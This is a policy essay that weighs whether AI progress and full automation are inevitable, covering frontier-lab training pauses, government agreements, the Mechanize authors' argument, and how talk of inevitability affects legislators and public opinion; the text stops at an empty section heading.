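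This argument is much stronger for the whole American industry than for one company. If only Anthropic paused, Chinese developers could go on learning from OpenAI and Google, which are both much closer to Anthropic than China is. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training. Anthropic must have trained the model earlier, so the release was not a response to the pause, but anyone waiting for a new OpenAI model could use Anthropic's instead.

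People who work at the frontier companies describe the same difficulty. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include the OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

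Amodei thinks one company's good practice can spread without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence also pushes others to race. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a response proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

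The main disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. If a few extra months are enough, American companies could probably slow down for that long under a national law and still stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, far longer than the American lead, so he believes China would have to agree to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. He thinks it should resume only if China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it safely can.

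### What governments have agreed

The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet both deadlines without slowing down, though the auditors might later help check whether a company that claimed to have paused really had.

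OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want binding rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic's Amodei would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects bitter disputes about when to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. President Trump, however, told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

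Talks with China have produced even less that would slow AI development. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. The incident channel could still be useful, because governments that want to limit AI together will need a way to tell each other when something goes wrong.

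### A lawsuit and public opinion

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, but each may decide independently to produce less. A joint pause is therefore legally riskier than a pause by one company, although it would achieve far more.

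Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid much of the problem by requiring every frontier company to slow down, since the companies would then not need to make a deal with each other.

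In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own new AI company that July. In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Neither appeal has stopped companies from working towards more capable AI.

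Many Americans share the campaigners' worry about speed. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. This suggests that politicians could support a slowdown without offending most voters, but not that they would gain much, because people who dislike the speed of AI may still vote on prices or immigration. They may also oppose a particular law to slow AI if it makes a service they use more expensive.

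### A pause that would settle more

These events may show that developers can stop when they decide to, so the pace of AI is up to them. They may also show that pauses are short and partial, and that continued research or competition soon makes up for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they control their own training, but neither has shown that it can do much to change when powerful AI arrives.

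A pause would be much better evidence that developers can slow AI down if it was expensive, outsiders verified it and competitors joined in. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all put off their largest training runs for six months and stop using their newest models for research. Auditors would need to see how each company used its chips, because otherwise a company could carry on with a large run by calling it "small-scale research". They would also need to know each company's original schedule, or a company could claim credit for a delay caused by a late delivery of chips.

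If all three companies kept to such a pause while losing customers to developers outside it, the claim that competition makes restraint impossible would look much weaker. The inspections might also persuade each company that the others would probably hold back, and in the trust game that is enough to make holding back the better choice. If one company cheated, or if Chinese developers closed the gap during the pause, determinists would have a much stronger case.

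A six-month pause would not show that the companies could hold back for a decade, especially when lenders and suppliers are counting on their growth. The scientists who paused genetic engineering in 1974 resumed after seven months under new rules.

Anthropic's decision in January will be a smaller test. If it begins training on schedule, outsiders will want to know what standard of security and alignment it required and who checked that the standard was met. If it waits longer while OpenAI and Google train larger models, it will be giving up more than it has so far. That would be good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of its position in the race, but it might not delay dangerous capabilities much, because the other two could still develop them.

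## The argument that full automation by AI is inevitable

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate people's jobs. In an October 2025 essay, they argue that full automation is inevitable, meaning that AI and robots will do virtually every job people do without needing human workers. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers may slow but not keep from the valley floor, rather than to a ship's captain who picks a destination and steers around storms, as people like to imagine. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused, Barnett and colleagues would expect AI to end up in the same place a little later.

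They don't number the steps of their argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can in principle do any task that people do.
2. A feasible technology appears soon after its prerequisites.
3. Bans fail when a technology offers a large and quick advantage.
4. Machines that fully replace workers outcompete tools that assist them. Full automation will therefore come whatever anyone chooses.
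5. The benefits of full automation exceed its costs. People should therefore hasten it.

"Inevitable" is a very strong word for a conclusion that depends on four premises all being true. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent. Full automation might still happen if one of them were false, but this argument would no longer show that it is inevitable.

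### Whether machines can do every job

Barnett and colleagues assert the first premise without defending it, but it can be defended well. The human brain is a physical system, and no known law of physics stops a machine from doing the same work. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) discuss philosophers such as John Searle who have doubted that anything non-biological could really be intelligent. Even if Searle was right, a machine that understands nothing could still translate contracts and clean floors, and employers pay for those results.

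Machines are still a long way from doing every job in practice. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, from start to finish. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. The rate increased more than sixfold in nine months, but AI still failed at about five out of six projects.

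Physical work is harder to automate. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was only in early production in November 2026. According to an Economist article summarized in *The Economist yazdı*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, doing a task once is very different from doing it hundreds of times a day for years. If a robot gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing a hundred-step job without a mistake. To have a 99 per cent chance, it would have to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time.

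In some jobs, customers care that a person does the work. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* gives the example of chess. Computers have beaten the best players since 1997, but by 2022 the game was more popular than it had been for fifty years, because people want to watch other people play. Susskind also thinks people may insist on human judgment in moral matters, which could include sentencing a criminal, even if a machine would reach the same verdict.

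These cases make the first premise false if it means literally every task. They weaken the conclusion less, because it is about virtually every job. Few people earn a living from chess, and it is hard to say how many would earn one from work that customers or voters wanted to keep human.

### Inventing AI and using it everywhere

The history of multiple discovery supports the second premise, but it is better evidence for whether a technology will exist than for when. The history of bans supports the third premise mainly for great powers and for technologies without good substitutes.

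Both premises are about whether somebody builds a technology, whereas full automation depends on how widely people use it. One laboratory can invent a machine that does legal work, but replacing lawyers with it would take decisions by law firms, clients, courts and legislatures in every country.

Barnett and colleagues say that any nation that refuses AI will fall far behind. This is a strong argument against refusing AI altogether, but a country could use AI for most work and reserve some jobs for people. How much it would lose depends on what happens if AI can automate 99 per cent of the work needed for scientific and technological progress, but not the rest. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, calls this question the weakest point in his own forecasts.

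Suppose making a product takes 99 hours of work that AI can do and one hour that the law reserves for people. A country with a fixed number of workers could then make at most a hundred times as much as before, because it would run out of people to do the remaining hour. A rival that automated that hour too would not have this limit. But even if the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy today, it would take about 18 years to become a hundred times larger. Until then, the country might lose little by reserving that hour for people. The competitive pressure to automate would be much stronger where a person slows down something urgent, such as shooting down a missile.

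### Robots and vacuum cleaners

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their fourth premise with the example of cleaning a room. If inventors give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, every room still needs a cleaner. If they build a humanoid robot that does the whole job, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once with no people involved. On this view, tools that assist workers are popular now only because AI can't yet do the whole job.

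The history of chess supports those who argue that full automation is inevitable. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. People believed for a time that such teams would beat computers playing alone. Susskind writes that it is no longer clear that the person adds anything.

The economist David Autor is more hopeful about human workers. Autor (2024) thinks AI could help people with some basic training to make decisions that only doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts make now. A nurse with a good diagnostic program, for instance, might take over part of a doctor's job. But Autor is describing what AI could do if people use it well, so Barnett and colleagues can agree that this will happen for a while. They would expect AI to eventually outperform the nurse, as a computer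 outperformed Kasparov at chess.

A robot also has to be cheaper than the person it replaces. According to DonanımHaber, a humanoid robot that would have cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs about $50,000. If it lasts five years and needs $5,000 a year for power and repairs, it costs $15,000 a year. That is less than a full-time cleaner earns in the United States and much more than one earns in India. The average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, so robots may eventually become cheaper than cleaners in India too.

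Comparative advantage gives economists a more general reason to doubt that machines will do everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to write and for people to clean.

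Susskind stresses that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages people could live on. If an hour of the machine's time costs $20, it can clean a room for $2, so nobody will pay a person more than $2 for the hour it takes them to clean the same room. If the machine's time falls to $1 an hour, the most a person can earn is 10 cents an hour. Hardly anyone would work for that if they had any other income, so there might be something close to full automation despite comparative advantage.

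The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep a different kind of work. They predict that more and more of people's jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, much as they did with electricity. Airlines offer a precedent. Computers do most of the flying on a modern airliner, but regulators still require two pilots, even though airlines would save money without them.

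The fourth premise is therefore most convincing where customers care only about the result and nobody has to answer for mistakes. Elsewhere, whether AI that replaces workers outcompetes AI that assists them depends partly on rules that people make. Those rules might not last, since a country that dropped them could undercut the others, but international aviation has kept its two-pilot rule through decades of fierce competition.

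### How fast institutions change

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly. Narayanan distinguishes four stages, each with its own delays: inventing AI methods, building products, early use of those products, and organizations changing to take full advantage of them. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

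The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy an AI system while its doctors quietly consult a chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, so the two must have measured different things.

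Bold users of AI determine how fast an industry automates only where they can take business from everyone else. A software company that replaces its programmers with AI can undercut its rivals within months, but a clinic that replaces its doctors will lose its licence. The AI Futures Project's argument is strongest for AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products.

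Recent developments have weakened part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In September 2025 they wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to building AI that improves itself, and admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened. AI is now speeding up research at the leading companies. But their main claim is about what happens outside those companies, where faster research doesn't by itself change things like licensing laws.

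Slow adoption is also compatible with inevitability. Steam power did spread, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article published by the IMF (2025), found that it brought large gains in Britain only after 1830, about half a century after James Watt's engine went on sale. Barnett and colleagues could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed and conclude that full automation will take sixty years instead of twenty. They would then have to explain why sixty years of elections, court cases and labour negotiations would not affect the form automation took.

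### The record of long-range forecasts

Fisher and Severini criticize confident predictions about the distant future of technology. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had studied how quickly coal production doubled, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis estimated that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

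Such mistakes are hard to avoid because growth that will soon level off can look just like growth that won't. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year forever, while another also starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the first is 32 and the second is about 31, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After fifteen years the first is 32,768 and the second is about 970.

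This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts when full automation will happen. Barnett and colleagues give no date, so they only need to assume that any limit on AI's abilities is above what human workers can do.

It is now much more reasonable than it was in early 2025 to expect AI to match people at most intellectual work. In January 2025, Fisher and Severini cited two reasons for doubt that seemed good at the time. The economist Daron Acemoglu had argued that systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than people where nobody had good data on the right answers, and research had shown that AI can deteriorate when it learns from its own output. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems that no person had solved, so neither difficulty has turned out to be a general barrier.

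Fisher and Severini distinguish between calling such a future likely and calling it certain, and that distinction still matters. They cite a study that found research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort than the last. AI may supply the extra effort, but nobody knows whether it will do so in every field, including those where experiments take months.

### Who would get the benefits

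Barnett and colleagues predict that full automation will bring material abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. It might also end chronic pain and let people shape their own emotions. They say the benefits will probably far exceed the costs, which they barely discuss.

Even if full automation increases total output, most people could be worse off. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. Automation then doubles production to 200, but wages fall to 10 because machines do nearly all the work. The workers have lost five-sixths of their income. To restore it, the government would have to give them a quarter of the economy's output. The government could easily afford this, but someone would have to make it do so.

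The blogger Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is an unusually useful critic of Barnett and colleagues because Keller is also a technological determinist, who thinks that how a society produces things largely predicts what it will be like. Growing rice, for example, requires a large group to control the irrigation, while a family can grow wheat on its own. Governments that live off oil or minerals have less reason to treat their citizens well than governments that need them to work. Full automation would mean that no government needed its citizens to work. Citizens would then have to depend on the kindness of their rulers or on whatever power they still had, and Keller thinks neither is likely to protect them.

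Barnett and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this objection, because they also believe economic incentives determine what societies do. If competition forces companies to stop employing people, it might also force governments to stop spending on people who contribute nothing to the country's strength.

Oil states suggest that the outcome is less fixed than Keller fears. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. The Gulf monarchies also provide generously for their citizens but give them little say in government. So people whose labour isn't needed may live comfortably, and whether they have any power seems to depend a lot on the institutions they already had. But Norwegians could still go on strike, and their government still needed people as soldiers and police. Full automation could remove those protections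 as well.

*Human agency at stake*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer senyakk, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that the distribution of its consequences is. It argues that most people lack control over technology because they don't own it. That seems right but incomplete, because ownership may be harder to change later. Workers who still have jobs can strike for a share in the companies automating their work, but they will have less to bargain with once the work is gone.

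### Why inevitability is no reason to hurry

Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. But they admit that barriers can delay full automation and that governments may be able to regulate its use. Choices can therefore matter a great deal even if full automation is inevitable. A twenty-year delay would let many people now in their forties finish their careers, and regulation could determine who owns the robots.

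Keller makes the same point with the stream. Most water flows downhill eventually, but some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller also thinks that the American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all bound to become independent of Britain. But they did so in very different ways, and the route mattered to the people who lived through it. In India, the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

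Barnett and colleagues must also assume that people's choices can affect when full automation arrives, since otherwise nobody could hasten it. If some people can hasten it, others can presumably delay it, and the question is which they should do.

Even if full automation is inevitable, that is no reason to hasten it, just as the fact that everyone will die is no reason to die sooner. Barnett and colleagues recognize this, so they added the fifth premise. But that premise compares the benefits of full automation with its drawbacks, when the decision is between having it earlier and having it later. If full automation is inevitable, people will get the benefits either way. Hurrying brings them sooner, and it may also change the chance that things go badly.

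Suppose full automation has an 80 per cent chance of going well, and that the benefits would then last until 500 years from now. Waiting a year gives up one year of benefits, so it is worthwhile if the extra preparation raises the chance of success to more than about 80.2 per cent. Someone who counts only the next forty years would need it to rise to about 82 per cent. Waiting has a downside on either view, since about 60 million people die every year and new cures might save some of them. Waiting helps only if people use the time well and a more reckless developer doesn't take the lead.

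Keller takes the harm of delay seriously, and wants self-driving cars and other lifesaving technology to spread faster. But Keller says that speeding up increases every risk of the transition, because society has less time to prepare. "Every" is too strong, since faster progress might prevent a disaster such as a pandemic. Barnett and colleagues don't compare these risks, and Keller is right that they should.

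### The company behind the essay

Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, announced the new company in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* covers the announcement, in which the founders said they would produce simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. They will have more customers and fewer opponents if companies and the public believe that full automation is inevitable. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

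The founders' commercial interest does not make their argument wrong, and they may have started the company because they already believed what they now say. Drago, who rejects their determinism, also co-founded a start-up. Still, their interest is a reason to check what they left out, most importantly any serious account of the downsides of full automation.

The job advertisement also fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. If the same technology will arrive at about the same time whoever works on it, an engineer who joins Mechanize can take little credit for the cures, and one who refuses will prevent very little harm. If the engineer's work would significantly change the timing, turning the job down might too, and the engineer needs to know whether sooner is better.

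## What belief in inevitability does

If many engineers believe, rightly or wrongly, that turning down a job at Mechanize would change nothing, the company can hire more easily and automation may arrive sooner.

### How an expectation confirms itself

In 1948 Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. His example was a run on a sound bank. If depositors hear that the bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and it fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

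Legislators could do the same with AI. Suppose 60 of the 100 US senators want a law to slow it down, which is enough to overcome a filibuster. But 45 of them will vote for the law only if they expect it to pass, because they don't want to annoy donors for a lost cause. If those 45 expect it to fail, it gets 15 votes, and they conclude that they judged their colleagues correctly.

Developers can make the same mistake in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma they would race anyway, so belief in inevitability does no extra harm. The belief is self-fulfilling only if people would act differently without it and could change the outcome by doing so.

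Expectations can also speed up a technology by attracting money. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on this trend, so each supplier could invest in new equipment knowing that the others were preparing for the same date. But confidence isn't always enough. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about a thousand reactors by 2000. Utilities ordered many reactors but then cancelled over a hundred, and in 2000 the country had 104.

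The process can also work in favour of restraint. Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters, polls and government summits have made uncontrolled AI look more harmful, which makes a moratorium more feasible. The summits led to an international network of AI safety institutes. These institutes mostly study and test AI without limiting it, but they give each government some evidence that others are worried too.

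### The Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach picked out passages that expressed a general idea about AI and grouped them into themes. Three ideas kept recurring: AI will bring tremendous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Ten of the witnesses came from the technology industry, out of a total that Leach gives as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

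William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. Leach thinks senators got such ideas from the industry. That may be true in general, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor two hearings earlier.

Leach also finds it contradictory that companies call AI unstoppable and then warn that regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if AI will be developed somewhere whatever Congress does, but regulation could make American companies lose their lead. But anyone who argues this is admitting that Congress has a lot of influence over who develops AI and how fast.

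Leach's main example of the belief affecting policy is Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. Some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but on 25 July 2023 Blumenthal said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to the Gold Rush, with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

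The official U.S. Senate record supports only part of this. Blumenthal did dismiss a pause while discussing the training of American workers, but soon afterwards he spoke of a national oversight body "doing licensing and registration". In his opening remarks that day, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he likewise called AI "an exorable flow of development", presumably meaning "inexorable", and then asked for licences, independent testing and enforceable laws. Six weeks later he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists legal accountability for harms among the plan's other aims.

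Blumenthal believed that AI development would continue, and he wanted strict rules for it. His belief may even have made him keener on regulation, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has good reason to want regulators in place.

Leach's argument about the pause is stronger. Blumenthal expected no pause because AI had no rules, but Congress makes the rules, so he was partly predicting what he and his colleagues would do. Still, a transcript can't show whether he would have supported a pause if he had thought it possible. He may have disliked the idea for other reasons and found it more polite to call it unrealistic.

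The senators also heard that their choices mattered. Yoshua Bengio told the July hearing that the right regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. At the last of the six hearings, in September 2024, Blumenthal said two witnesses had assured the senators "the horse was not out of the barn", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He still feared that Congress would again do too little too late. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law. Belief in inevitability may have contributed, but so may lobbying, disagreement about the details, and other business.

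### Essays by Altman and Amodei

Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that AI companies make their own plans look like the course of history. The paper is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that both men distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AI as the next stage of human progress and mention risks without letting them change the conclusion. They also make their companies seem essential while saying almost nothing about competitors or profits.

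Barkett's best example is Altman's summary of how AI got to where it is today: "deep learning worked". That summary leaves out the people who chose to spend billions of dollars on deep learning, and the other methods they could have paid for.

Barkett's other examples are weaker. One is Amodei's remark that humanity was heading towards democracy, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei explicitly avoids claiming inevitability, and the trend he describes is political. Another is Altman's statement that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the path to the new age. Barkett takes "path" to imply that the destination already exists, but Altman's wording still makes reaching it depend on what people do.

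Barkett thinks the two essays are alike mainly because the companies are in the same position, since competitors would normally want to sound different. Two essays published within weeks of each other are thin evidence for this, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Comparing them with essays by enthusiasts who don't run AI companies would help. If an equally hopeful university scientist wrote in the same way, optimism about AI would explain the style better than running an AI company would.

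Barkett does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI, or to know whether they persuaded readers. Two years after writing his essay, Amodei argued for slower progress and delayed a training run, so writing it had not committed him to moving as fast as possible.

### Determinism in three rival camps

Like companies, some advocates with different views of AI talk as if the future were settled. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps and finds determinism in all of them. The texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalized people.

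| Text | What it predicts | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Governments worldwide halt or strictly control development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Markets and technology bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism hold them back |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI deepens existing inequality | Affected communities direct research and refuse harmful systems |

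The last column shows why "determinism" is too strong a word. All three camps think people can change the outcome, but they disagree about who should do so and which changes would be good. Similarly, a doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, because the doctor thinks treatment can change the outcome.

Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better point about remedies. Each camp presents its own remedy as the only one that could work, so a politician who listens to any of them may overlook more modest measures. But they go too far when they look for determinism in government policies such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They find it there because the order used an amount of computing power (10²⁶ operations) to decide which models needed extra oversight. Most rules need some threshold, and the order let officials change this one.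 Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how ideas like these reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

### The missing experiment

Researchers can test whether talk of inevitability changes people's minds by giving similar people different descriptions of AI and comparing their views. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such talk changes support for AI regulation.

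Experiments on other messages suggest that wording can matter:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.
- Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, studied 2,500 UK residents. Making them feel more vulnerable to automation did not increase their support for redistribution, but adding rhetoric that led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair did.
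- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Concern about AI rose when the messages were about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

Jeffrey's result is the most relevant, because people who think nobody is responsible for job losses may be less likely to call them unfair, though Jeffrey did not test this. Psychologists have found that people defend a social system more when it seems hard to escape or unlikely to change. This suggests that calling AI inevitable might make people more accepting of it, but doing so could also alarm them into wanting more regulation. *Wired to fail?* (2026), a climate experiment planned for spring 2026, addresses the similar question of whether telling people that human psychology makes inaction natural discourages them from acting.

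An AI version would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which participants read packets of articles that use different language about AI. One packet could say that AI will replace half of all office jobs whatever governments do, and another that it will replace half unless governments prevent it. Both packets should give the same number of jobs, so that differences in people's answers don't come from the size of the threat. Researchers should ask separately about a pause, rules for using AI, and help for workers, because someone who thinks AI is unstoppable might give up on a pause but want more help for workers.

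Even a clear result would be about ordinary readers. Senators hear from lobbyists, staff and voters for years, so one article would probably influence them much less.

### What people expect and what they want

Surveys show that many people want limits on AI that they don't expect to get. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on some advanced AI. But around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. If exactly half did, at least 23 per cent of respondents must have wanted slow development but expected fast development.

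Daniel Colson, whose organization polls Americans about AI policy, told TIME that voters do not see stopping AI development as an option but overwhelmingly want guardrails. Blumenthal's position is similar. The polls can't show whether more people would support a pause if they thought one was possible.

People can also resist AI in their own lives. In a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, 42 per cent said they deliberately limited how much AI they used (King's College London, 2026, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*). The most common reasons were concerns about privacy and security (29 per cent) and a preference for working as they already did (22 per cent). Generation Z used AI more regularly than millennials or baby boomers, but was also more likely to limit its use.

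In the same survey, 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. At least 12 per cent must therefore have limited their own use while believing this, so the belief does not make everyone give up. But the question was about their own exposure, and they may well think that a government could restrict AI. They are probably right that they can't avoid it alone. Someone who never opens a chatbot may still apply for a job at a company that uses AI to sort applications, and would need a law or a company policy to get a person to read theirs.

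The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose slowly, from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026. People have not grown fonder of AI as it has become more familiar.

### Who benefits from the claim

Critics say that belief in inevitability hides decisions. "AI will eliminate 500 jobs at the bank" describes the same event as "the bank's directors will dismiss 500 people", but the staff can learn whom to argue with only from the second. Leach similarly attributes the pursuit of ever more general AI to choices by powerful people at a few companies.

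Leach cites an earlier case described by Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A farm workers' organization sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the objectors as opponents of technology, although the lawsuit was about whom a public university should serve.

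Companies that develop AI or sell its chips profit if legislators think limits are futile. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025) describes AI as "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". But calling AI "irredeemably" harmful is itself determinist, because it implies that no choice about design or use could make AI good. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects examples of people who defy talk of inevitability and argues that they can influence how technology develops. These examples are evidence against the claim that nobody can change anything.

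As with Mechanize's essay, a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Dally's employer sells chips, but he was right that nobody can take back published algorithms. Campaigners for a pause also have a reason to play down the obstacles to one.

Denying real constraints can also lead to bad policy. Record companies sued the music file-sharing service Napster, and it shut down in 2001. Its users moved to other services, some of which had no central server to close. The companies wrongly thought they could end file sharing and spent years suing over copying they could not stop, while legal services were slow to arrive. It would still have been wrong to conclude that musicians could never again earn money from recordings, since many people now pay for streaming.

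A legislator can respect such constraints without treating every unlikely law as impossible. Suppose a law to slow AI has a 5 per cent chance of passing and working, in which case it would prevent 100 units of harm, and trying to pass it takes effort equivalent to 2 units. On average, the attempt would prevent 5 units of harm, which is more than enough to justify the effort, but a legislator who rounds 5 per cent down to zero will never try.

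## What human control over AI's direction would consist of

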